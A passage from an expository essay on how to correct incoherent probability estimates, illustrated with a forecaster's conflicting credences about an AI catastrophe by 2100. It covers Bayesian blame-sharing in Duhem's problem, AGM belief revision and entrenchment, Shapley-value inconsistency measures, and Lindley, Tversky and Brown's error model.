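The choice of distance can also affect whether an organisation with several incoherent forecasters gets the same result if it corrects their credences before combining them or afterwards. In Pettigrew's example, Amira gives 0.5 to a flu pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to its denial, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Linear pooling takes a weighted average, which is 0.32 and 0.40 with weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito. Correcting this average by squared distance gives the pandemic 0.46, and so does correcting Amira to 0.7 and Benito to 0.3 before averaging. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaging first gives 0.44 and correcting first gives 0.48.

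Geometric pooling multiplies the credences together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Combined with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it gives the pandemic a credence of 0.496 in either order.

Pettigrew also considers a one-step method, which picks the coherent set with the smallest weighted average distance to all the forecasters. He proves that, apart from constant multiples, squared distance is the only additive Bregman divergence for which all three methods agree under linear pooling. If we measure from the coherent set, Kullback-Leibler is the only one for which they agree under geometric pooling. The proof for linear pooling shows that φ′ of an average must equal the average of the φ′ values. Only a straight line has this property, so φ must be quadratic. Geometric pooling requires φ′ to turn products into sums, as a logarithm does.

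These results do not favour either pair. Pettigrew sees them as extending an argument that someone already has for a distance or a pooling method. A survey organisation that averages probabilities, as AI Impacts does with its fitted curves, would have a reason to correct incoherent answers by squared distance if it also thought that the order should not matter. Pettigrew thinks it should not, because if the methods give different results and nothing favours one of them, whoever picks one cannot justify the choice. He accepts that knowing why the forecasters are incoherent might justify a particular order, but he finds the one argument of this kind that he examines weak.

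Linear and geometric pooling both have drawbacks. Pettigrew has argued that if coherent people pool their credences in any way other than linearly, there is some alternative that they all expect to be more accurate. But linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether the group learns something before or after pooling. That is why averaging gave Dana, Eli and Farah a credence in catastrophe given AGI of 29 per cent if they pool before learning that AGI will arrive, and 50 per cent if they learn it first. Geometric pooling, with equal weights, gives a credence in catastrophe of about 21 per cent before they learn this and 50 per cent afterwards, whether they pool first or learn first.

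## The Duhem problem: assigning blame among beliefs tested together

Scientists face a problem like the forecaster's. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict a result, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the samples are pure. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

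Sometimes an auxiliary assumption is at fault. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew of every large planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Gershman (2019) cites this case to show that protecting a theory can lead to discoveries, although psychologists commonly regard the habit as a flaw in human reasoning.

In 1951, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's claim from physics to all knowledge. He held that experience tests our beliefs only as a whole, including our beliefs about mathematics and logic, so a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. On Duhem's view, the forecaster can blame any of her three answers, and on Quine's she could also blame the product rule that they jointly violate.

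### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English doctor and chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. If so, all the elements might consist of hydrogen. Chlorine's atomic weight should then have been 36 times hydrogen's, but chemists measured 35.83. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), Prout and the Glasgow chemist Thomas Thomson attributed such gaps to experimental error and proposed adjusting the measured weights to fit the theory.

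Other chemists blamed the theory. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas recalls in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) that almost everyone in England accepted Prout's hypothesis, while chemists in Germany and France did not. They trusted the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, whose analyses had convinced him that atomic weights have no simple relation to one another.

Better measurements did not close the gap. In the 1840s Jean de Marignac of Geneva showed that Prout's unit had to be halved to fit chlorine, and he thought the principle might survive with the smaller unit. In 1857 Jean-Baptiste Dumas allowed quarter units as well. Each change made the hypothesis easier to satisfy, and with quarter units no weight can be more than 0.125 from a permitted value.

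Stas began his research with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. He weighed the same element against two or three others, using different methods, and found that some results fitted the principle and others could not. By 1860 he considered the principle an illusion.

However, his weights for ammonium and nitrogen differed by 4.02, although ammonium contains four hydrogen atoms and should have weighed exactly 4 more. Either he had made a small error with silver nitrate, or the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong by one part in 200. He thought the weight of hydrogen was more likely to be wrong.

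Chlorine's atomic weight is 35.45, so the measurements were roughly right. But the Linda Hall Library notes that the discovery of isotopes in the early twentieth century removed many of the difficulties with Prout's hypothesis. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and about 37, which average 35.45. Both sides had wrongly assumed that all the atoms of an element weigh the same.

### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

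In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), the philosopher Jon Dorling develops an answer he first published in 1979. A scientist starts with a credence in each belief and uses Bayes' rule to revise these credences after the prediction fails.

In the simplest case, someone has credence t in one belief and a in another. She treats them as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change her credence in the other. Then she learns only that they are not both true.

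The forecaster can apply this to her two catastrophe estimates. Before comparing them, she asks how likely each is to be about right, meaning close to the credence that her evidence supports. She is 0.9 sure of her direct estimate and 0.6 sure of the one she calculated from her timeline and the odds of alignment. She then finds that one is 0.05 and the other 0.20, so they cannot both be about right.

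| Which estimate is about right | Before the clash | With t = 0.9 and a = 0.6 | After the clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ta | 0.54 | 0 |
| Only the direct one | t(1 − a) | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Only the calculated one | a(1 − t) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither | (1 − t)(1 − a) | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The clash rules out the first row. The other three rows add up to 1 − ta, or 0.46, and Bayes' rule divides each by that total so that they add up to 1 again. Her credence that the direct estimate is about right becomes

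t(1 − a)/(1 − ta) = 0.36/0.46 = 0.78

Her credence in the calculation falls to a(1 − t)/(1 − ta), or 0.13. She was 1.5 times as sure of the direct estimate as of the calculation, and now she is six times as sure.

The reason is clearer in odds. The clash multiplies the odds on each belief by the probability that the other is false. The odds on the direct estimate fall from 9 to 3.6, because the calculation had a 0.4 chance of being wrong. The odds on the calculation fall from 1.5 to 0.15, because the direct estimate had only a 0.1 chance of being wrong.

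If she had been 0.6 sure of the direct estimate and 0.9 sure of the calculation, the blame would reverse, and her confidence would fall to 0.13 in the estimate and 0.78 in the calculation. If she had been 0.8 sure of each, both would fall to 0.44, and the clash would give her no reason to prefer either.

The same method can divide the blame within the calculation. Suppose she was 0.75 sure of her timeline probability and 0.8 sure of her conditional catastrophe probability. Together these make her 0.6 sure of the calculation, ignoring the chance that two errors cancel. After the clash, she should be 0.46 sure of the timeline probability and 0.57 sure of the conditional probability.

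These figures do not determine what credence in catastrophe she should adopt. She might weight the candidates, 0.05 by 0.78 and 0.20 by 0.13, and add the results to get 0.065. But she also needs an estimate for the case where neither figure is about right. If that estimate is 0.10, her answer is about 0.074. Depending on the estimate, her answer could be anywhere from 0.065 to 0.152.

### What the clash leaves out

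The simple formula uses only the fact that two beliefs cannot both be true. A measurement of 35.83 provides more information, because some of the remaining possibilities make such a value more likely than others do. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the Bayesian method to Prout's hypothesis in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They gave early nineteenth-century chemists a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis and 0.6 in the accuracy of the measurements. After the result for chlorine, these became 0.878 and 0.073. We can reproduce their figures by assuming that the measured value was twice as likely if Prout was right and the measurements were faulty as if Prout was wrong. This doubles the weight of the first case from 0.36 to 0.72, out of a total of 0.82, so the credence in Prout's hypothesis is 0.72/0.82,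 or 0.878.

Dorling's own example concerns the moon, which appeared to be speeding up slightly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the effect. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers had derived the prediction by assuming that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a credence of 0.9 and this assumption 0.6. He also estimated that scientists gave only 2 per cent of their credence in rival theories to ones that could explain the effect without such influences.

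| Example | Starting credences in theory and auxiliary assumption | Using only the clash | Using the likelihoods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.878, 0.073 |
| Moon | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.897, 0.003 |
| Moon, with the credences reversed | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.067 |

In the last row, the auxiliary assumption starts out more probable than Newton's theory but still takes most of the blame. Dorling concludes that the most probable belief does not always lose the least probability, and that how well the alternatives explain the result matters more. He contrasts the moon case with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories could explain why living standards rose instead, so the failure badly damaged Marx's theory.

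The size and direction of the gap between the forecaster's two estimates can also be evidence about which one is wrong. Suppose she thinks that multiplying long chains of premises usually makes estimates too low, as people who worry about the multiple-stage fallacy believe. Her calculated estimate is higher than her direct one, which would be surprising if the calculation were faulty. If this makes the gap a quarter as likely in the case where only the direct estimate is right as in the other cases, the weight of that case falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Her confidence in the direct estimate should then be 0.47 instead of 0.78, and her confidence in the calculation 0.32 instead of 0.13.

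In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens separated the effect of learning that a theory and an auxiliary assumption are not both true from the effect of everything else in the evidence. He proposed using only the first effect to assign blame when the second is negligible. He also dropped the requirement that the theory and the assumption be independent, replacing *a* in the formula for the theory with the credence in the assumption given the theory.

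This matters to the forecaster if she tends to be careful with both estimates or with neither. Suppose she is 0.65 sure of the calculation given that her direct estimate is about right, instead of 0.60. After the clash she should be 0.76 sure of the direct estimate and only 0.04 sure of the calculation. The chance that neither is about right is then 0.20, compared with 0.09 if she had been 0.60 sure.

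Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens defended his approach in a further reply. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares his model with Dorling's and favors Dorling's. The reversed moon example supports the critics, because evidence beyond the clash determines which belief to blame. The simple formula is therefore safest for the forecaster when she has no idea how her estimates tend to go wrong.

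### Where the starting credences come from

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo compares the Bayesian solution to a homework assignment to find starting credences that justify the blame scientists have already assigned. Mayo's *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* argues that such reconstructions do not show which hypothesis scientists *ought* to blame. She thinks scientists often solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately.

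The chlorine example illustrates her complaint. Howson and Urbach showed that their conclusion survives a lower starting credence in Prout's hypothesis. If that credence starts at 0.7 instead of 0.9, it ends at 0.65, while credence in the measurements ends at 0.21. But a follower of Berzelius might have started with 0.2 for the hypothesis and 0.9 for the measurements. The same calculation would then have given 0.05 and 0.86, so he would rightly have blamed Prout's hypothesis.

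*The Duhem Problem* adds that reconstructing the beliefs of people long dead takes "heroic assumptions". Stephan Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods for analysing scientific reasoning. But he doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose account of how theories survive failed predictions Dorling had examined.

Dorling argued in 1982 that a conclusion need not depend on exact figures. In the moon example, the auxiliary assumption takes most of the blame even if its credence starts at 0.99. It falls to 0.165, while the credence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

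But the forecaster's conclusion is less secure. A modest change in her starting credences can change which estimate she blames, and someone who already wants to keep the 0.05 can easily claim to have been 0.9 sure of it. Her starting credences are more credible if she writes them down before she compares the two estimates. They would be more credible still if she could base them on a record of how reliable each kind of estimate has been.

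### A contradiction found by reflection

The forecaster discovers her contradiction by thinking about numbers she already has, while a chemist who weighs chlorine learns something new about the world. This difference is not decisive, because the moon example is closer to the forecaster's case. Astronomers already had the observations, and Adams corrected the mathematics.

Even so, Bayes' rule is harder to apply to a conflict discovered by reflection, because a perfectly coherent person would have noticed it at once. If the forecaster had both figures in mind, she should never have given a probability of 0.54 to both being about right.

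One solution is for her to judge the two methods before she compares their results. Someone can coherently be 0.9 sure that the kitchen clock is right and 0.6 sure that the bedroom clock is right until she sees that they show different times. Similarly, the forecaster can coherently trust both methods until she learns that one gives 0.05 and the other 0.20.

But suppose she knew about the clash when she said she was 0.9 sure of one estimate and 0.6 sure of the other. The estimates cannot both be right, so these credences should sum to at most 1, but they sum to 1.5. She is therefore incoherent about which estimate to trust as well as about AI. The nearest coherent credences are 0.65 and 0.35 by squared distance, or 0.60 and 0.40 by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Neither pair is close to the 0.78 and 0.13 that Bayes' rule gives someone who held the same credences before learning of the clash.

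The clash also gives her no information about AI, just as she can't learn the time from two clocks that disagree. Stas could weigh silver and chlorine again, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

She can still copy his practice of checking one method against another. Suppose she makes a third estimate by a separate route and gets about 0.20 again. She was 0.7 sure that this route would give the right answer, and thinks a wrong answer would have a one-in-five chance of being near 0.20. By Bayes' rule, her credence in the calculation rises from 0.13 to 0.64, and her credence in the direct estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.33. The third estimate therefore shifts the blame from the calculation to the direct estimate, but only if its errors are independent of the calculation's.

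## Ranking beliefs by how readily they are given up

To divide blame among conflicting estimates with Bayes' rule, the forecaster has to say how sure she was of each one before she noticed the conflict. A ranking only requires her to say which beliefs she would give up more readily. Philosophers call this kind of ranking entrenchment, and they developed it for full beliefs, which a person treats as certain, rather than for credences.

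### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985), and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, the belief set, that contains everything its members imply. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it.

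The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three kinds of change. Expansion adds a sentence and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. To revise their beliefs to include "there will be no catastrophe", a person first removes "there will be a catastrophe" (contraction) and then adds the new sentence (expansion).

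Contraction, or giving up a belief, is the difficult step. If two beliefs together imply a third, a person who gives up the third must also give up at least one of the two. *Belief Revision* identifies the main problem as specifying which to give up.

AGM theory requires a contraction, the operation of giving up a sentence, to meet six postulates. The resulting beliefs must include all their own consequences. They must not include the unwanted sentence, unless it is a logical truth. The contraction must add no beliefs, and it must change nothing if the person did not believe the sentence. It must treat logically equivalent sentences the same way. The sixth postulate, Recovery, is meant to prevent needless losses by requiring that the person regain all her old beliefs if she puts the sentence back.

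Recovery is controversial. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells him that she had a child. Recovery implies that he should again believe she had a son and a daughter.

Alchourrón and colleagues construct contractions by listing the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply the unwanted sentence. The person selects one or more of these parts and keeps the beliefs common to all the selected parts. These contractions are exactly the ones that satisfy the six postulates, but the postulates do not determine which parts to select.

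Suppose a commentator holds four full beliefs:

- AGI will come by 2100.
- Unaligned AGI would be catastrophic.
- Alignment will fail, meaning that nobody will learn how to align AGI, whether or not anyone builds it.
- There will be no catastrophe.

Any three of these can be true together, but they imply that the fourth is false. Because every sentence follows from a contradiction, her belief set contains every sentence. All contradictory belief sets are therefore identical, and no contraction can recover the differences between them. According to the encyclopedia, logicians avoid this problem by using a belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently.

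Her base has four largest consistent parts, each leaving out one belief. She can select any combination of them, which gives fifteen possible results. She loses one belief for each part she selects, so selecting all four leaves her with none of her original beliefs. All fifteen results satisfy the corresponding postulates for belief bases.

### How entrenchment selects a contraction

Gärdenfors and Makinson added the ranking in 1988. Their entrenchment ordering has five conditions:

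- If one belief is at most as entrenched as another, and that one is at most as entrenched as a third, the first is at most as entrenched as the third.
- If one sentence implies another, the implied sentence is at least as entrenched, since nobody can give it up and consistently keep the sentence that implies it.
- "Both p and q" is at least as entrenched as p or as q. Together with the previous condition, this makes it exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two.
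- If the belief set is consistent, the sentences the person does not believe rank lowest.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

The ordering then determines a single contraction. When a person gives up p, she keeps a belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

For example, suppose the commentator begins with only the first three beliefs, which imply a catastrophe, and then accepts that there will be no catastrophe. "There will be a catastrophe or AGI will come" is equivalent to "if there is no catastrophe, AGI will still come". Under the rule, she keeps her belief in AGI only if she holds this conditional more firmly than she held her belief in a catastrophe. The table gives two possible orderings, with higher numbers for greater entrenchment.

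| Sentence | Ordering A | Ordering B |
|---|---|---|
| There will be a catastrophe | 1 | 1 |
| If there is no catastrophe, AGI will still come by 2100 | 2 | 1 |
| If there is no catastrophe, alignment will still fail | 1 | 2 |
| Unaligned AGI would be catastrophic | 3 | 3 |
| Belief she gives up | Alignment will fail | AGI will come by 2100 |

She concludes that someone will learn to align AGI if she uses ordering A, and that AGI will not come by 2100 if she uses ordering B. Both orderings meet all five conditions, and she starts with the same beliefs and gets the same news in each case.

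She could not have given up the news, because AGM revision always accepts the newest sentence. If she had first believed that there would be no catastrophe and then accepted that alignment will fail, she might have given up "there will be no catastrophe" instead. So the order in which she formed her beliefs affects which ones she can give up. Some later theories allow news to be rejected. In David Makinson's screened revision, for example, a person rejects any news that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs.

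### What could justify an ordering?

Beliefs cannot be ranked by entrenchment according to their probability, even though evidence is the obvious basis for such a ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, two propositions each have a probability of 0.96 and their conjunction has a probability of 0.94. The conjunction must be as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two propositions, but it is less probable than either.

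Evidence can still matter because some beliefs support others. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob does not. Similarly, a commentator who expects no catastrophe only because she thinks alignment will succeed should drop that expectation if she stops believing alignment will succeed.

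Gärdenfors proposed that people should keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power and informational value, so they should usually give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature. This might favour keeping the general claim "unaligned AGI would be catastrophic" over a forecast with a date attached. But a claim can explain a great deal if true and still be poorly supported, so its explanatory power is a weak reason for thinking it true.

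An ordering could also record only how attached a person is to her beliefs. Hans Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* explains entrenchment as comparative retractability. One belief is more entrenched than another if, on learning that they are not both true, she would keep the first and give up the second. The ranking then describes what she would do, so it cannot also be her reason for doing it. *Belief Revision* raises the related worry that such orderings could reflect personal preferences. The five conditions don't rule this out, because a dogma can satisfy them as well as a carefully tested belief can.

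There may also not always be one best ordering. Lindström and Rabinowicz treat revision as a relation between an old belief set and several equally reasonable new ones. They drop the assumption that a person can compare how entrenched any two beliefs are. Dropping it seems realistic for someone who has never asked herself whether she is surer about AGI or about alignment.

### Rott's criticism of minimal change

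Rott argues that AGM theory does not ensure that belief changes follow either of the two maxims philosophers often say it rests on: change as little as possible, and give up the least entrenched beliefs when there is a choice.

He argues against the first maxim by listing the sentences on which each possible revision differs from the old beliefs. Suppose the commentator accepts that there will be no catastrophe. She could keep her belief that AGI will come, or she could forget everything except the news and its consequences. If she forgets, she loses "there will be a catastrophe or AGI will come", which she would otherwise have kept. If she keeps her belief in AGI, she gains "AGI will come without a catastrophe", which she would not have gained by forgetting. So neither list of changes contains the other.

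Rott proves that if news contradicts the old beliefs, then for any two different revisions that accept it, neither revision's changes are a subset of the other's. If a revision is minimal whenever no other revision makes only some of its changes, every such revision is minimal. That includes total amnesia, which keeps only the news and its logical consequences, and which the AGM postulates permit.

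He objects to the second maxim because AGM theory can tell a person to give up the more entrenched of two conflicting beliefs. In an AI version of his abstract example, someone believes that AGI will come and, more firmly, that there will be no AI catastrophe. She believes most firmly that an AI catastrophe would require AGI. Since "there will be no AI catastrophe" implies "if AGI comes, there will be no AI catastrophe", this conditional is also more entrenched than her belief that AGI will come.

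Now she learns that there will be an AI catastrophe. She can no longer keep both the belief in AGI and the conditional. Under AGM theory, she keeps the belief in AGI even though it is less entrenched, which is sensible because a catastrophe would require AGI. So what she should give up depends on how all her beliefs fit together, not only on which of the two is less entrenched.

A defender of minimal change might apply the idea to contraction, where a person gives up beliefs and adds none, so a smaller loss is clearly a smaller change. Rott replies that the advantage disappears once the person adds the new information, because someone who kept more beliefs will also draw more new conclusions. Another defence would count only the loss of *true* beliefs, but Rott shows that minimising this loss would force people to have an opinion on every question, including those they know nothing about.

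A third defence is to minimise changes to the entrenchment ordering as well as to the beliefs. Rott takes an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, in which a person with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. If she changes her beliefs and their ordering as little as possible at each step, she ends up no longer believing that Fred is red.

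*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines a workable notion of minimal change, under which a change is acceptable if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The resulting constraints are weaker than the AGM postulates, so they permit even more revisions. Rott criticized the usual account of what motivates AGM theory, but he took no position on whether people ought to be conservative about their beliefs.

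### From dropping a belief to moving a number

A person can have coherent credences in four conflicting claims without giving up any of them. At most three of the commentator's four beliefs can be true, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 3. She could give each one 0.75. If she gave each 0.80, the total would be 3.2, and she could restore coherence by lowering one credence to 0.60 or all of them to 0.75.

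*On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny 2010) describes a measure of inconsistency based on the highest credence a person can coherently give to every statement in a set. If n statements conflict but removing any one would make them consistent, that credence is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two statements and almost 1 for a million. In a lottery with a million tickets, for instance, someone can coherently be nearly certain that each ticket will lose and nearly certain that one will win.

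Bayes' rule can never lower a credence of 1, so someone who represented full beliefs as credences of 1 could not give any of them up, whereas AGM theory was built to model giving up full beliefs.

A credence also does not show how readily a person would change it. Someone may give 0.5 to heads on a coin she has tossed a thousand times, and 0.5 to one player beating another in a tennis match when she has never heard of either. One good tip should change her credence about the match, while a few more tosses should hardly change her credence about the coin. Methods that find the nearest coherent correction use only the stated numbers, so their corrections do not reflect this difference.

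If the forecaster did rank her three answers, she would know the order in which to change them but not how much to change each one. Suppose her direct estimate of 0.05 is the one she would give up most readily. She should then change it first, but the ranking does not determine whether she should raise it all the way to 0.20 or stop at 0.12 and adjust the other two as well.

### Sharing out the blame

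Computer scientists have tried to replace the ranking with a calculation. They start from minimal inconsistent subsets, which are sets of statements that conflict but become consistent if any one of them is removed. To restore consistency, a person has to remove or change at least one statement in each subset.

Hunter and Konieczny show why we can't assign blame to a statement just by removing it and seeing how much inconsistency disappears. Suppose someone believes "it is raining", "it is raining and cold" and "it is not raining", and we count a set of beliefs only as consistent or inconsistent. Removing either of the first two leaves a contradiction, so neither gets any blame, although both contradict "it is not raining".

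Hunter and Konieczny therefore use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. If the statements are added one at a time, each is blamed for any inconsistency that appears when it is added. A statement's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. In the example, "it is not raining" gets two-thirds of the blame and the others get one-sixth each. Its larger share reflects how many statements it contradicts, but it may still be the true one.

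Hunter and Konieczny prove that if we measure inconsistency by counting minimal inconsistent subsets, the members of each subset share the blame for it equally. The commentator's four beliefs form a single such subset, so each gets a quarter of the blame.

*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (Thimm 2012) extends the method to probabilities. It measures inconsistency as the smallest total absolute change that makes the stated probabilities coherent. For the forecaster's 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05, this is 0.15, achieved by raising her direct estimate to 0.20. Lowering only the conditional credence would require a change of 0.1875, and lowering only the timeline probability would require a change of 0.60.

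The Shapley value does not blame the direct estimate, however. Since any two of her answers are coherent together, the inconsistency appears only when the third arrives. There are six possible orders, and each answer comes last in two of them:

| Answer that arrives last | Number of orders | Inconsistency when it arrives | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 (0.80) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
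| Catastrophe given AGI (0.25) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe (0.05) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Thimm finds the same pattern for a person who assigns a probability of 1 to B, 1 to A given B, and 0 to A. Each statement gets a third of the blame. This result does not depend on his measure, because any measure that scores consistent sets as 0 treats the three statements alike. The Banzhaf value, an alternative mentioned in *Decomposing Inconsistencies*, also gives them equal blame.

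Even if her three answers are equally to blame, changing them by equal amounts may not make them coherent. If she moved each answer by 0.05 in the direction that narrows the gap, she would have 0.75 for AGI, 0.20 for catastrophe given AGI and 0.10 for catastrophe. But 0.75 × 0.20 is 0.15, which is more than 0.10, so she would still be incoherent.

The shares become unequal when some answers take part in more conflicts than others. Suppose she adds her credences of 0.12 and 0.08 in the two routes to catastrophe. Each exceeds her direct estimate of 0.05 and so conflicts with it. If the blame for each minimal conflict is split equally among the answers in it, the direct estimate now gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3 out of a total of 3, the two routes get 1/2 each, and her other two answers get 1/3 each. The direct estimate's share of the blame rises from 33 to 44 per cent, even if the new credences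 only repeat her calculated 0.20.

Minimal conflicts can also leave out a probability that needs to change. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that no measure of inconsistency can meet three conditions that Thimm had claimed his own measure met. The conditions are that the measure is zero only for consistent sets, ignores statements that belong to no minimal conflict, and changes only slightly when a probability changes slightly.

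The proof uses an example like this one. Someone assigns a credence of 0.51 to AGI with catastrophe, 0.50 to AGI without catastrophe, and 0.80 to AGI. The first two add up to 1.01, which is impossible, and they form the only minimal conflict, so the 0.80 gets no blame. Lowering the 0.51 to 0.50 removes that conflict, but the two credences then imply that AGI is certain, which is 20 percentage points above the stated 0.80.

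## Correcting the least reliable estimate most

Methods that assign blame by counting conflicts treat a carefully researched credence and a wild guess alike. When surveyors' measured angles and distances cannot all belong to one flat triangle, by contrast, they adjust every measurement a little and the least reliable ones most. In the late 1970s Lindley, working with the psychologist Amos Tversky and the decision analyst Rex Brown, proposed treating credences the same way.

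In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978, published 1979) give an example of their own incoherence. One of them estimated how another would die, giving 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to another disease and 0.12 to unnatural causes, which add up to 0.95 instead of 1. He then supposed that the death would be natural and gave heart failure 0.41 and cancer 0.31. The ratio of heart failure to cancer should be the same in both sets of estimates, but it was 1.22 in the first and 1.32 in the second.

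A person can estimate the same probability both directly and by decomposition. If each estimate draws on some information that the other misses, combining them should give a better answer than either alone. Repeating one estimate and averaging the results, as a surveyor does to reduce errors, works badly for credences because people remember what they said last time.

### Stated credences as noisy readings

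Lindley and colleagues distinguish a person's stated credences from her underlying ones. They suppose that the underlying credences are coherent and that she distorts them when she puts them into numbers. An investigator, who may be the same person in a more reflective mood, works backwards from the stated numbers. The simplest version of their model makes four assumptions:

- A stated credence depends on the underlying one, but not in any further way on whether the event will happen.
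- The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the underlying credence, so they are as likely to be too high as too low.
- The typical size of the error is the same for every credence on the log-odds scale, because people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more finely than those near one half.
- The errors in different answers are independent.

The investigator can then estimate the person's underlying credences (the internal approach), or treat her statements as evidence about the event and revise his own credence in it (the external approach).

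Suppose a forecaster gives an event a credence of 0.60 and its denial 0.30. The 0.30 implies 0.70 for the event, so she has given two estimates of its probability. The internal approach averages their log-odds, which gives 0.65. For the external approach, suppose the investigator starts at 0.50 and knows that forecasters like her typically give about 0.73 to events that happen and 0.27 to events that do not. Her estimates are closer to 0.73 than to 0.27, so he raises his credence to 0.77. In an extreme case, a meteorologist might say 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one. Anyone who knew this could be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

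The external approach answers the question most people care about, but it requires a record of what forecasters say before events that happen and before events that do not. A weather forecaster builds such a record within months. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody knows what forecasters say before one.

The internal approach needs no such record, but it depends on an underlying credence that may not exist. Ana made up her 0.05 when a journalist called, and she may have had no settled opinion for the number to distort.

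### How the shortfall divides

For outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the internal approach leads to a short formula. Let q be a stated credence, π the underlying one and σ the standard error, which is the typical size of the error. The variance is σ². Suppose the errors are independent and normal on the ordinary probability scale, and the investigator has no prior view about the underlying credences. The most probable coherent set is then the one that minimises

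the sum over outcomes of (π − q)²/σ²

on condition that the π's add up to 1. Dividing by σ² makes it costly to move an answer with a small error. As with the earlier corrections, a tiny increase in any credence must cost the same at the minimum, so (π − q)/σ² has the same value, k, for every outcome. Each corrected credence is therefore q + kσ². If the stated credences add up to S and the variances add up to V, then S + kV = 1, so k = (1 − S)/V and

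π = q + (σ²/V)(1 − S)

Each credence takes a share of the shortfall equal to its share of the total error variance. The table shows how the forecaster's shortfall of 0.15 divides under different standard errors.

| Standard errors for no AGI, AGI without catastrophe, and catastrophe | No AGI | AGI without catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.274 | 0.674 | 0.053 |
| All equal | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
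| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0.150 |

In the top row, the catastrophe estimate has 2 per cent of the total variance (0.0004 of 0.0204), so it receives 2 per cent of the shortfall and rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent. In the bottom row, it has two-thirds of the variance and rises to 15 per cent.

The corrections from earlier sections correspond to particular beliefs about error. Minimising squared distance amounts to assuming that all the errors are the same size. Multiplying every credence by the same factor, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence does, is equivalent to assuming that each credence's variance is proportional to the credence. Lindley and colleagues' log-odds assumption makes the variance roughly proportional to q²(1 − q)². Under that assumption, the correction would raise the forecaster's catastrophe probability to only about 5.4 per cent.

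The shortfall gives some information about the errors. With the standard errors in the top row, the total of her three answers would have a standard error of √0.0204, or 0.14, so a shortfall of 0.15 is unremarkable. If she claimed a standard error of 0.02 for every answer, the total would have a standard error of about 0.035. The shortfall would be more than four times that, and she would have to admit that she had overstated her precision somewhere. But the shortfall tests only the sum of the variances, and her corrected catastrophe probability depends on how that sum is divided among the three answers.

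### Errors in a chain of estimates

The formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful in her case because she calculated both the 0.20 for no AGI and the 0.60 for AGI without catastrophe from her timeline probability of 0.80. If the 0.80 is too high, the 0.20 is too low.

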